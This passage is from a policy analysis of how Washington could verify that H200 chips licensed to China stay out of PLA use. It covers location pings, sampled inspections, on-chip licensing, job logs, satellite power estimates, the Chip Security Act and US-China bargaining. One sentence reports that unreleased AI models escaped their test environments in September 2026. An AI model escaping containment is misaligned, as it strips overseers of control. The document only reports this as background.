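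Beijing could reduce the risk by declaring quantities without locations. To judge substitution, American officials need to know roughly how many chips the PLA has and where it gets them, but not which building they are in. The baseline could start as a broad range, such as 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend-equivalents, which Beijing could narrow as more H200s arrived. Beijing would still have to declare where the imported chips are, but they should all be at civilian sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, because checks there would be much harder.

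Even a range would reveal something Beijing wants to hide. A low figure would show American planners that the PLA was behind, and a high one would be an argument for stopping the sales. A range wide enough to protect the secret might also hide a swap of 30,000 chips.

### Promises after delivery

Under BIS's *§ 748.10 People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement*, the statement from China's commerce ministry is valid until the listed quantities have shipped, and nobody may alter it once it is issued. It works for documenting a shipment but is poorly suited to a chip that will run for years, because it expires before most opportunities for misuse arise.

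Beijing could instead renew its declaration every year while the H200s were in use, and report any new order that gave the military access to them. If it stopped, Washington could hold back undelivered batches and refuse new licences. These penalties matter only while China wants American chips and can get them, so they would have little effect as long as Nvidia's shipments remain stopped.

None of these penalties would work in a war, because Washington would already have ended the sales and would have nothing left to withhold. Beijing could use the mobilisation law to take over the data centres, even if its declarations years earlier had been honest. When American officials decide how many H200s to license, they should therefore assume that the PLA could use all of them in a war.

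## Which disclosures could be checked without trusting the buyer?

American officials could find out roughly where an H200 is without trusting the buyer. To learn who uses the chip and for what, they would need access to the data centre or its records, and the buyer controls both. No current technical check would show how many Chinese chips the PLA receives.

### Timing a signal

Location verification uses a ping, a short message that a trusted server sends to a chip. The chip signs its reply with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. In 10 milliseconds a signal can cover at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so a chip that replies in that time is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

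The true distance is usually shorter than the reply time implies, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may be due to these delays rather than distance. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

Suppose an American company sells a chip to a data centre in Singapore, and the chip normally answers a local server in 2 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 200 kilometres of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the replies slow to 30 milliseconds or stop, officials have a reason to ask the owner where the chip is.

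The same test would do little to detect misuse of an H200 licensed to Tencent, because that chip is allowed to be in China. If somebody moved it 20 kilometres across the city to a military institute, the round trip would change by at most 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could hide. If a PLA unit rented time on it instead, the chip would stay where it was and every ping would look normal. Chips stored in Hong Kong would not respond to pings because they would be switched off.

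In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise describes how he and two colleagues compared the available ways of locating chips. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and GPS were not secure enough. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in pings and would use inspections to follow up the leads they produce. The comparison covers chips that have left their approved location, so it is a poor guide to finding a forbidden tenant using chips that are still there.

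The technology to track AI chips' location is nearly ready. Google was already tracking its own chips in 2025, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

### Visiting and counting

An inspector can read a chip's serial number and see whose building it is in, which a ping cannot establish. Nor does the inspector have to find every chip on the buyer's list. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and the inspector looks for *n* of them, chosen at random from a long list, then:

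**Chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If a buyer has transferred 500 of its 10,000 H200s, *f* is 5 percent, and a search for 60 serial numbers has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the buyer has transferred only 16, the number that one PLA laboratory asked for, the chance is about 9 percent. By the same formula, inspectors would have to look for nearly 1,900 chips to raise the chance to 95 percent.

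This works best when the visit is a surprise, so that the buyer doesn't know which numbers the inspector will pick and has no time to rearrange the building. Even then, the inspector learns only where the chips were that day. Visits also need trained staff, of whom BIS has few, and the consent of China's commerce ministry.

### Limits built into the chip

Engineers could also restrict what a chip does after it is sold. Tao Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, describes several options in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

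- Metering keeps a count of how much work a chip has done, without revealing the customer's data.
- With offline licensing, a chip needs a permit that the seller renews from time to time. Without a current permit, it slows down or stops.
- Limits on bandwidth slow the exchange of data between chips, so that a buyer can run finished models but struggles to train large ones. Selling chips in fixed sets has a similar purpose.

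Licensing would give Washington a way to penalise a buyer after the last delivery, which it now lacks. If an H200's permit expired every three months, a buyer caught helping the PLA could lose the use of chips it had already paid for. The permit would not reveal the misuse, so BIS would still need another way to discover it.

Bandwidth limits would protect the American technological lead more than they would hinder the PLA. A laboratory simulating radar reflections on 16 chips could probably do so within one small set.

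These features are less mature than pings. Burga thinks chipmakers could introduce location checks with little delay but may need years of research to secure some of the other features. Buyers would have the hardware in their own buildings, so the features would have to resist tampering, and a government has far more resources for tampering than a smuggler does. Beijing's suspicion of hidden controls in American chips is another obstacle.

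### Records of the work

A data centre's logs can show which account used which chips, when and for how long. The operator could also keep the code, the data and some intermediate results from each job. An inspector would then rerun parts of a few randomly chosen jobs on a computer that both sides trusted. A matching result would show that the record described a real computation.

The logs also have to be complete. Logs and meters are much more useful together because comparing them can reveal unlogged work. If the logs account for the work of 8,000 chips while the meters show 10,000 busy, a fifth of the work is missing from the logs.

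The formula for detecting missing chips also works for hidden jobs. Suppose an inspector examines 150 randomly chosen hours of work, each done by a single chip, in a cluster of 10,000 chips. The inspector has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one hour of the PLA's work if the PLA is using 200 of the chips, but only a 21 percent chance if it is using 16.

These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the inspector recognises military work on sight. An engineer might tell a missile from a bridge in an airflow simulation, but a model that summarises supply documents for an army does much the same computation as one that does so for a supermarket. An inspector could more easily establish the type of computation. Scher and colleagues, in their proposed agreement to prevent superintelligence, would begin by determining whether chips were training new models or running existing ones.

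Cloud customers would object to a foreign inspector reading their data. The two sides could keep the data inside a sealed computer that reports only whether a job matched its record, but that would make it even harder to judge the job's purpose. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies for such checks had not yet been built or stress-tested, so BIS could not rely on them for chips it licenses now.

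### Electricity and satellite images

The United States can estimate the size of a large data centre without anyone's permission, using satellite images of the building, its cooling equipment and its electricity substation. An H200, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so a site that uses 150 megawatts could hold about 100,000 of them.

That estimate is an upper limit because the building may also house other equipment, and an analyst can't tell from the roof or the power line whether the chips are H200s or Ascends. An analyst might compare the estimate with the buyer's declaration. If Tencent declared 20,000 chips at a site with enough power for 100,000, officials would want to know what the rest of the power was for.

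Small military users would escape notice. Sixteen H200s would draw about 24 kilowatts, which is too little to stand out in an ordinary office building. If an Ascend uses about as much power as an H200, 30,000 Ascends in one new military data centre would need around 45 megawatts, and an analyst might well find the site. If the same chips were spread over 5,000 headquarters, each headquarters would need about 9 kilowatts for them.

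### The Chip Security Act

Congress has focused on the chips' location. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which covers the main classes of export-controlled AI chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Those classes include the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

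Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the March text:

- Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern".
- Within the same year, it must write a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering.
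- It may later require stronger mechanisms, which could take about four years from enactment.
- It may keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip, but does not have to.

On-site audits and electronic pings both qualify as mechanisms. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted periodic certifications from American companies that kept continuous and secure control of the chips. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the audits are only "periodic", when they should be random or at very short notice. The criticism is sound, and Congress's Cox committee made much the same demand about supercomputers in 1999.

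The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (December 9, 2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the annual defence bill, including the Act, within days. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the Act. Negotiators may have changed details of the March text.

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that exporting advanced chips required "confidence that they don’t end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Chip Security Act might provide very little of that confidence for H200s in China. It mainly addresses chips that end up in the wrong country, and a licensed H200 in Shenzhen is already in a destination of concern with American permission. If the Commerce Department accepted location pings for these sales, exporters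 could comply without anyone checking who used the chips. Commerce could instead require audits, which would at least confirm which building the chips were in and who owned them.

Nvidia has publicly campaigned against "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, replies that the text cannot be read to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. If that wording stays in the bill, the Act would not require chipmakers to add expiring permits either.

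Nvidia has been more accommodating in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the tracking requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Its trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March.

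Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had rehired as chief executive after his November resignation, appeared before Scott's committee on December 3. He said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In written testimony, he said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The statement took no position on the Act, but it makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend, since Nvidia already uses a tool for part of the job.

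### Should safeguards earn China easier terms?

Burga proposes that BIS set looser export limits for chips with good safeguards and tighter limits for chips without them. The proposal would amend an exemption in a January 2025 rule that allowed a firm in a partly restricted country to receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. Burga thought smugglers could exploit the exemption by setting up shell companies, and wanted to cut the limit to 200 in less trusted places such as Malaysia and Singapore. A firm there could still get 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, but BIS could apply the same principle to other licences.

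Burga's proposal excludes China and Russia because every safeguard carries some risk of circumvention, and a determined state is the most likely to succeed. In the countries the proposal does cover, even if someone defeated the safeguards, a firm could get no more usable chips than the old limit allowed. But if Washington sold China chips it would otherwise have withheld, and the safeguards failed, the PLA would gain chips because of the policy.

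This is a strong objection to treating safeguards as a reason to sell more H200s. It is a weaker objection to adding safeguards to H200s that Washington would license anyway. Washington has licensed H200s since January 2026 without requiring any of these features. If a safeguard on those chips failed, the United States would be about as well off as without it, unless officials had come to trust the safeguard and stopped looking for other evidence.

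Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that the United States and China could verify an agreement despite deep distrust. They would supplement chip tracking and inspections with intelligence, whistleblowers and monitoring of electricity use, so that no single safeguard had to be foolproof. Each government would do its own checks. Both would have a stake in the result, because each would fear what the other's superintelligence might do.

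Scher and colleagues have an easier task in one respect, because they want to stop very large training runs, which need thousands of expensive chips, whereas a ban on military use is supposed to cover even a laboratory with 16. Their rules would forbid training above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring above 10²², but neither limit would apply to a missile simulation, which is not AI training. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement and that verification could leak sensitive information. So one can accept their case for a treaty on superintelligence and still agree with Burga about selling H200s. However, such a treaty would establish a register of chips and a practice of inspection that governments could use for a later sale.

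### Renting instead of selling

An American company could keep its chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers. It could close an account within minutes, whereas Beijing could use its mobilisation law to take over H200s in China. Location checks would also be more useful, because a chip that belongs in Malaysia should never be in Shenzhen.

Renting would also change Beijing's incentives. Rented chips, like imported ones, can free Ascends for the PLA. But if Chinese companies gave up 10,000 Ascends and then lost their foreign accounts, they would immediately be short of compute. Beijing would have to weigh that risk before transferring the Ascends, which it would not have to do if the companies had imported their chips.

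A provider can see who signed the contract and who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. From the chips' activity and power use, it can often make a good guess at whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one.

The purpose of the work is harder to see. A provider that rents out whole servers usually can't see the customer's code, and recent Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted even from the machine's owner. A provider that runs a model for its customers receives their questions and could read them if its contract and the law allowed it. In either case, the provider may not know who its customer is working for.

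Cutting off a customer's rented access to chips does not take back models the customer has already trained and downloaded. Renting therefore limits future use of the chips far better than it limits what the PLA gains from finished models.

The advantages also depend on who runs the data centre. American prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was involved in smuggling Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times. The company denies wrongdoing. A provider that helped its customers evade the rules would be no better than a dishonest buyer. The safest provider would be a company from America or a close ally that allowed inspections and would lose more from a ban than from losing one customer.

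American politicians do not seem keen on renting either. In an opening statement, Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said that this "cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November 2026 remote-access rule lets Washington approve or refuse large rentals in new data centres, but an eight-chip rental falls far below its threshold.

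### Matching checks to disclosures

| What the buyer's side discloses | Most useful check | What the check can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | Pings and surprise inspections | Its region at any time, and its building on the day of a visit | Its building between visits |
| Who uses it | Tenant lists compared with logs and American intelligence; for rented chips, the provider's own accounts | Which accounts used the chips | Who is behind an account |
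| What they use it for | Random re-runs of recorded jobs, with meters to show missing work | Whether the records describe most of the real work | The purpose of ordinary-looking jobs, and many small ones |
| How the country allocates its other chips | Power use, satellite images and estimates of factory output | A rough national total, and perhaps a large military site | The PLA's share |

The last row is by far the weakest. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The gap is more than 160 times the computing power of 30,000 average Ascends, so the estimate is too imprecise to reveal a transfer of that many chips to the PLA. Even a perfect count of the total would not show who had the chips. To find that out, Washington would need a source inside the Chinese system or permission to inspect the military's computers.

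## Would the buyer's government agree, and for what in return?

China's government would probably agree to say where its companies keep their H200s, because it would lose little by doing so, but it would almost certainly refuse to say how much compute the PLA has. Whether it would accept anything in between depends on how badly it wants American chips and what else Washington offers.

### Beijing's stated position

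Chinese officials object to the export controls themselves. When BIS announced the first broad chip controls in October 2022, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to keep its technological dominance. In July 2026 embassy spokesperson Liu Chang said that China still opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technological and economic issues, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that later that month US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and Entity List designations, and Beijing threatened to retaliate.

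Chinese officials call the American worry about military use a pretext, and defend military-civil fusion as something other countries do too, including the United States. They don't address whether the Chinese military uses the chips. Flatly denying that any PLA unit uses Nvidia chips would be risky for Beijing, since a single procurement notice could disprove it.

Chinese law also gives the government control over most of the information Washington would want. The state secrets law covers information about defence and the armed forces. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and BIS enforces American law. Chinese officials can give that approval, so the laws would not excuse a refusal by Beijing itself.

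### The backdoor dispute

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get into the chip or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence of backdoors, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

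The accusation suited a government that wanted its companies to buy from Huawei, but it had some basis. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown American spies intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and tampering with it, and the Chip Security Act was already before Congress. In 2026 Beijing still cited cybersecurity fears as one reason for letting in so few H200s.

This makes chip-based checks harder to negotiate, because a chip that reports its location to an American server resembles what the regulator complained about. Beijing would find human inspectors easier to accept, since it can see what they do.

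The dispute also suggests a concession that Beijing could easily make. If Beijing really believes that Nvidia's chips are unsafe, it has its own reasons to keep them out of military networks, and it could publish an order forbidding the PLA to use them. Washington could trust a ban that served China's interests more than one granted as a favour. But the order would not stop the PLA from using Huawei chips that become available because other Chinese users have H200s instead.

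### How Beijing has rationed the H200

Beijing began limiting the H200 almost as soon as Trump offered it. According to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), Chinese authorities reportedly planned to restrict purchases and exclude some of the approved chips from subsidy programmes. In May 2026 Chinese companies were still holding back orders on Beijing's guidance. Reuters, quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, blamed "a tangle of requirements on both sides" and said an unexplained change on the American side had contributed.

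In July Beijing told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000. That is under half of what Chinese companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026).

China began allowing H200 imports case by case in August. *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 that summarises the Financial Times, says that each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency. ByteDance and Tencent each received about a tenth of the chips that the United States allowed them to buy, and Beijing kept the rest out of the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. Companies could use those chips in Hong Kong, but the city lacks the data centres for so many, and there were worries about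 its power supply. Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, most of them set aside for Chinese customers.

Beijing turned away most of the chips when Washington was asking it for almost nothing in return, so it is very unlikely to reveal military secrets to get them. Chinese companies want H200s much more than their government does, but they don't decide what the state discloses.

Beijing's reluctance may not last. It relaxed its limits in July because demand for compute had soared, and a worse shortage could make it relax them further. It might also offer more in return for Nvidia's newest chips, which are far ahead of anything China can make, than for the H200, which competes with what Huawei hopes to sell in a year or two. The newest chips would therefore give Washington the most bargaining power, but they are also the ones it is least willing to sell.

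The import approvals also give Beijing records it could easily share. The planning agency now has a file on each purchase, with the number of chips and the reason for buying them. Beijing could let BIS compare those files with what the same companies told Nvidia. A company that gave the two governments different reasons would have to explain the difference.

### The bargaining problem

The facts that would best reassure Washington are also the ones a military most wants to hide, and any figure for the PLA's compute, high or low, could be used against China. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this kind of trade-off makes arms control agreements rare, because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to make the inspected country less safe.

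Even a government with nothing to hide may refuse, because agreeing once invites further requests. If Beijing disclosed the PLA's records to get the H200, Washington could ask for the same when China next wanted chipmaking tools or aircraft engines.

This table uses invented figures to show the choice for an honest government, meaning one with no plan to shift chips to its military. The government values the chips at 10 and expects to face three similar demands later and get nothing extra in return.

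| | One-way disclosure | Both sides disclose | Neutral inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of answering now | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| Cost of answering three later demands | −12 | −12 | −3 |
| Value of the other side's answers | 0 | +16 | 0 |
| Result | −6 | +10 | +6 |

The government would gain 6 by answering if this were the only demand it ever faced, but the fear of setting a precedent turns that gain into a loss of 6.

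If both sides disclose, the buyer's government gets answers as useful as the ones it gives, and it no longer minds the precedent. But the Pentagon would have to report its own compute, and it would probably be as reluctant as the PLA. The exchange would also be unequal, because the side with less compute would reveal a weakness, while the side with more would mostly confirm what everyone assumed.

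Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for both electric cars and missiles, offer a more realistic exchange. China dominates their supply. Since April 2025 it has required export licences for several of them, and foreign buyers must state who will use them and for what. Some buyers have complained that Chinese officials ask for commercially sensitive details. Under wider controls, which China announced that October and later suspended, it would have refused nearly all exports to foreign military users. Beijing has asked American companies much the same questions that Washington asks about H200s. It also faces the same substitution problem, because Chinese magnets in an American car can free other magnets for an American missile. The two governments could agree to use the same form for both trades and give each other the same right to visit users.

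A neutral inspector would help by seeing the details and reporting only a conclusion. The inspector could read a cloud company's customer list and tell BIS whether any customer was a military body, without giving American officials private information about Chinese companies. A refusal would also be more informative, because an honest government would have less reason to refuse, while one that planned to divert chips would expect the inspector to find out and the sales to end.

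Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and no existing body does this work for AI chips. An inspector would help much less with checking the PLA's total compute, because a military that keeps Americans out of its computer rooms is unlikely to admit inspectors from a neutral country.

Beijing also has to trust Washington, because chip deliveries could stop at any time after China has shared secrets it can't take back. Washington reversed itself twice on the H20 in 2025, and Nvidia has now stopped shipping licensed H200s. A sensible Chinese negotiator would therefore release information in small amounts, each matched by a delivery.

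### Chips for a slower race

Washington could offer Beijing more than chips. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced systems after unreleased models escaped their test environments. The United States would find it hard to slow down if China did not.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring Beijing to a mutual deal on the pace of AI, and then to give up the throttling as part of that deal. Chip controls are the most obvious way to throttle a rival's AI industry. On this logic, Washington weakens its position whenever it licenses an H200 without getting anything in return, because it gives away part of what it could have offered.

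Washington has already given away some of its bargaining power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that Trump seemed to have received nothing from China for allowing H200 sales. He had secured a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering any chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) made the same criticism and added that China did not want the chips.

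The proposal depends on a threat that Beijing finds believable and painful. Beijing has watched American chip policy reverse several times, so it might reasonably wait for the next reversal. It can also retaliate, most obviously by withholding rare earths. The threat also weakens as Chinese factories improve.

Even a successful agreement could strengthen China's military. If China won't accept being second forever, the agreement has to let its computing power grow, perhaps with American chips, and the PLA could then get more compute than it would under a ban. Washington might accept a stronger Chinese military in return for protection from a dangerous superintelligence.

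### Plan A's rules for chips

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation written as a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, delay superintelligence until 2040, and publish all AI research so that dozens of companies can catch up.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, lists its rules for chips:

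- Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them must all register and accept inspections.
- A buyer needs government permission to resell chips.
- Data centres that train AI must publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they are running.
- Eventually, software in the chips would let either China or the United States halt their work at any time.

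The agreement is meant to work without trust, because each country would know where all the chips are and neither could cheat unnoticed. Both countries, not just China, would disclose where their chips are. The halt, like the expiring permits that Burga describes, would give Washington some power over chips already delivered. The AI Futures Project calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

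Plan A would also stop large companies from training new open-weight models (models that anyone can download) after 2030, so the PLA would lose its easiest source of new models. But companies would still have to publish their research, so anyone with enough compute could build similar models.

The halt seems to be the part that either government is least likely to accept. It would be a remote shutdown like the one China's regulator accused Nvidia of having, but openly agreed. No general would run a command system on chips that the enemy could switch off. If the two countries exempted their armed forces for that reason, they would no longer know where all the chips were, and civilian chips could be moved into the exempt data centres undetected. The blog post also says that the technology may not be ready in time and suggests cruder kill switches until it is.

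Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, tested a smaller piece of the idea in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Under their method, companies log how they use their chips and publish how much goes to research and how much to customers. They say the basic version is too easy to cheat to verify a slowdown, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough for slowing down research, but it is far too loose for a ban on military use. If a company has 100,000 chips, 6 percent is 6,000 chips, probably more than all the American chips in the PLA's visible orders.

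Even Plan A's defender thinks it will stay politically impossible until 2028 or 2029. He or she also calls the January 2026 decision to sell H200s "a dumb idea", although the rule allowing the sales includes customer checks and laboratory tests that already go some way towards the plan.

### Deals or strict enforcement

On December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared two directions for American policy. Under the transactional policy, Washington makes deals with China and channels Chinese demand for remote access through the big American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, it cancels the H200 licences and cracks down on smuggling and remote access. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use, including what they rent.

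| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chip factories struggle, strict enforcement leaves Chinese companies with about 70 percent less compute than a transactional policy would, assuming American compute is the same under both policies. If the factories do well, the reduction is about 40 percent. Strict enforcement therefore reduces Chinese compute most if the factories struggle, but its opponents say it makes that outcome less likely.

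The difference would appear before 2030. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12. That matters most if AI systems will soon be able to build their own successors, because a short lead could then become decisive. A promise to relax the controls would also be worth most to Beijing in that case.

These figures measure the whole country's compute, so they are a poor guide to what the PLA would gain. They also combine compute from H200 sales, smuggling and renting, without separating the three. Rhodium considers both policies incoherent unless Washington closes the illegal routes, because China has little reason to bargain for chips it can smuggle. It thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

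### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Bessent called this one of the trip's main achievements.

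Bessent mentioned "other safeguards" but described no disclosure, inspection or other check. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. President Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also included no way to check compliance.

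An outsider could hardly verify such a promise, because a missile looks the same on radar whether an officer or a program approved the launch. The promise also doesn't limit who may use an H200, so China could keep it even if the PLA used every chip Nvidia had sold there.

The agreement shows that the two governments can easily accept a mutual commitment that requires neither to reveal anything. They have not publicly gone further, even with a modest step such as telling each other which military systems the promise covers. Bessent said he had seen a "paucity of orders" for H200s from China, so Trump was not in a strong position to demand information in return for the chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

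### Whether to trade chips at all

Some former American officials oppose bargaining over chips at all. Jake Sullivan said in The Wire China's *walling off china* (2025) that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation", because the most advanced AI will bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender. The buyer's government could also break its promise after the chips arrive and still keep them.

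In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026), Bonnie Jenkins, who oversaw arms control at the State Department under Biden, adds an argument about allies. She points out that export controls work best when other countries restrict similar goods, and those countries will want to know whether Washington puts money or security first. Phillips-Robins raised the same worry about Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment.

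Jenkins argues against trading security for commercial gain, and the argument is weaker when the seller gets security in return. Jenkins's old office existed to negotiate agreements in which each side gave up something of military value. If Washington exchanged a limited number of chips for the right to inspect Chinese data centres, an ally might conclude that the controls were working.

Supporters of sales reply that refusing to sell also gives up leverage, because Washington cannot threaten to cut off chips that China already cannot buy. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues instead that a longer American lead would increase Washington's leverage over China. It also recommends developing verification technology so that governments that distrust each other can still make agreements.

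Both sides are partly right, because Washington's leverage comes from chips it has not yet delivered but might. It can't bargain with chips it has already delivered or has sworn never to sell. Refusing for now preserves the leverage only if Beijing believes the right offer would change Washington's mind. The leverage also shrinks over time. If Huawei matches the H200 in late 2027 and can make enough of its own chips, Beijing will have little reason to disclose anything in exchange for H200s.
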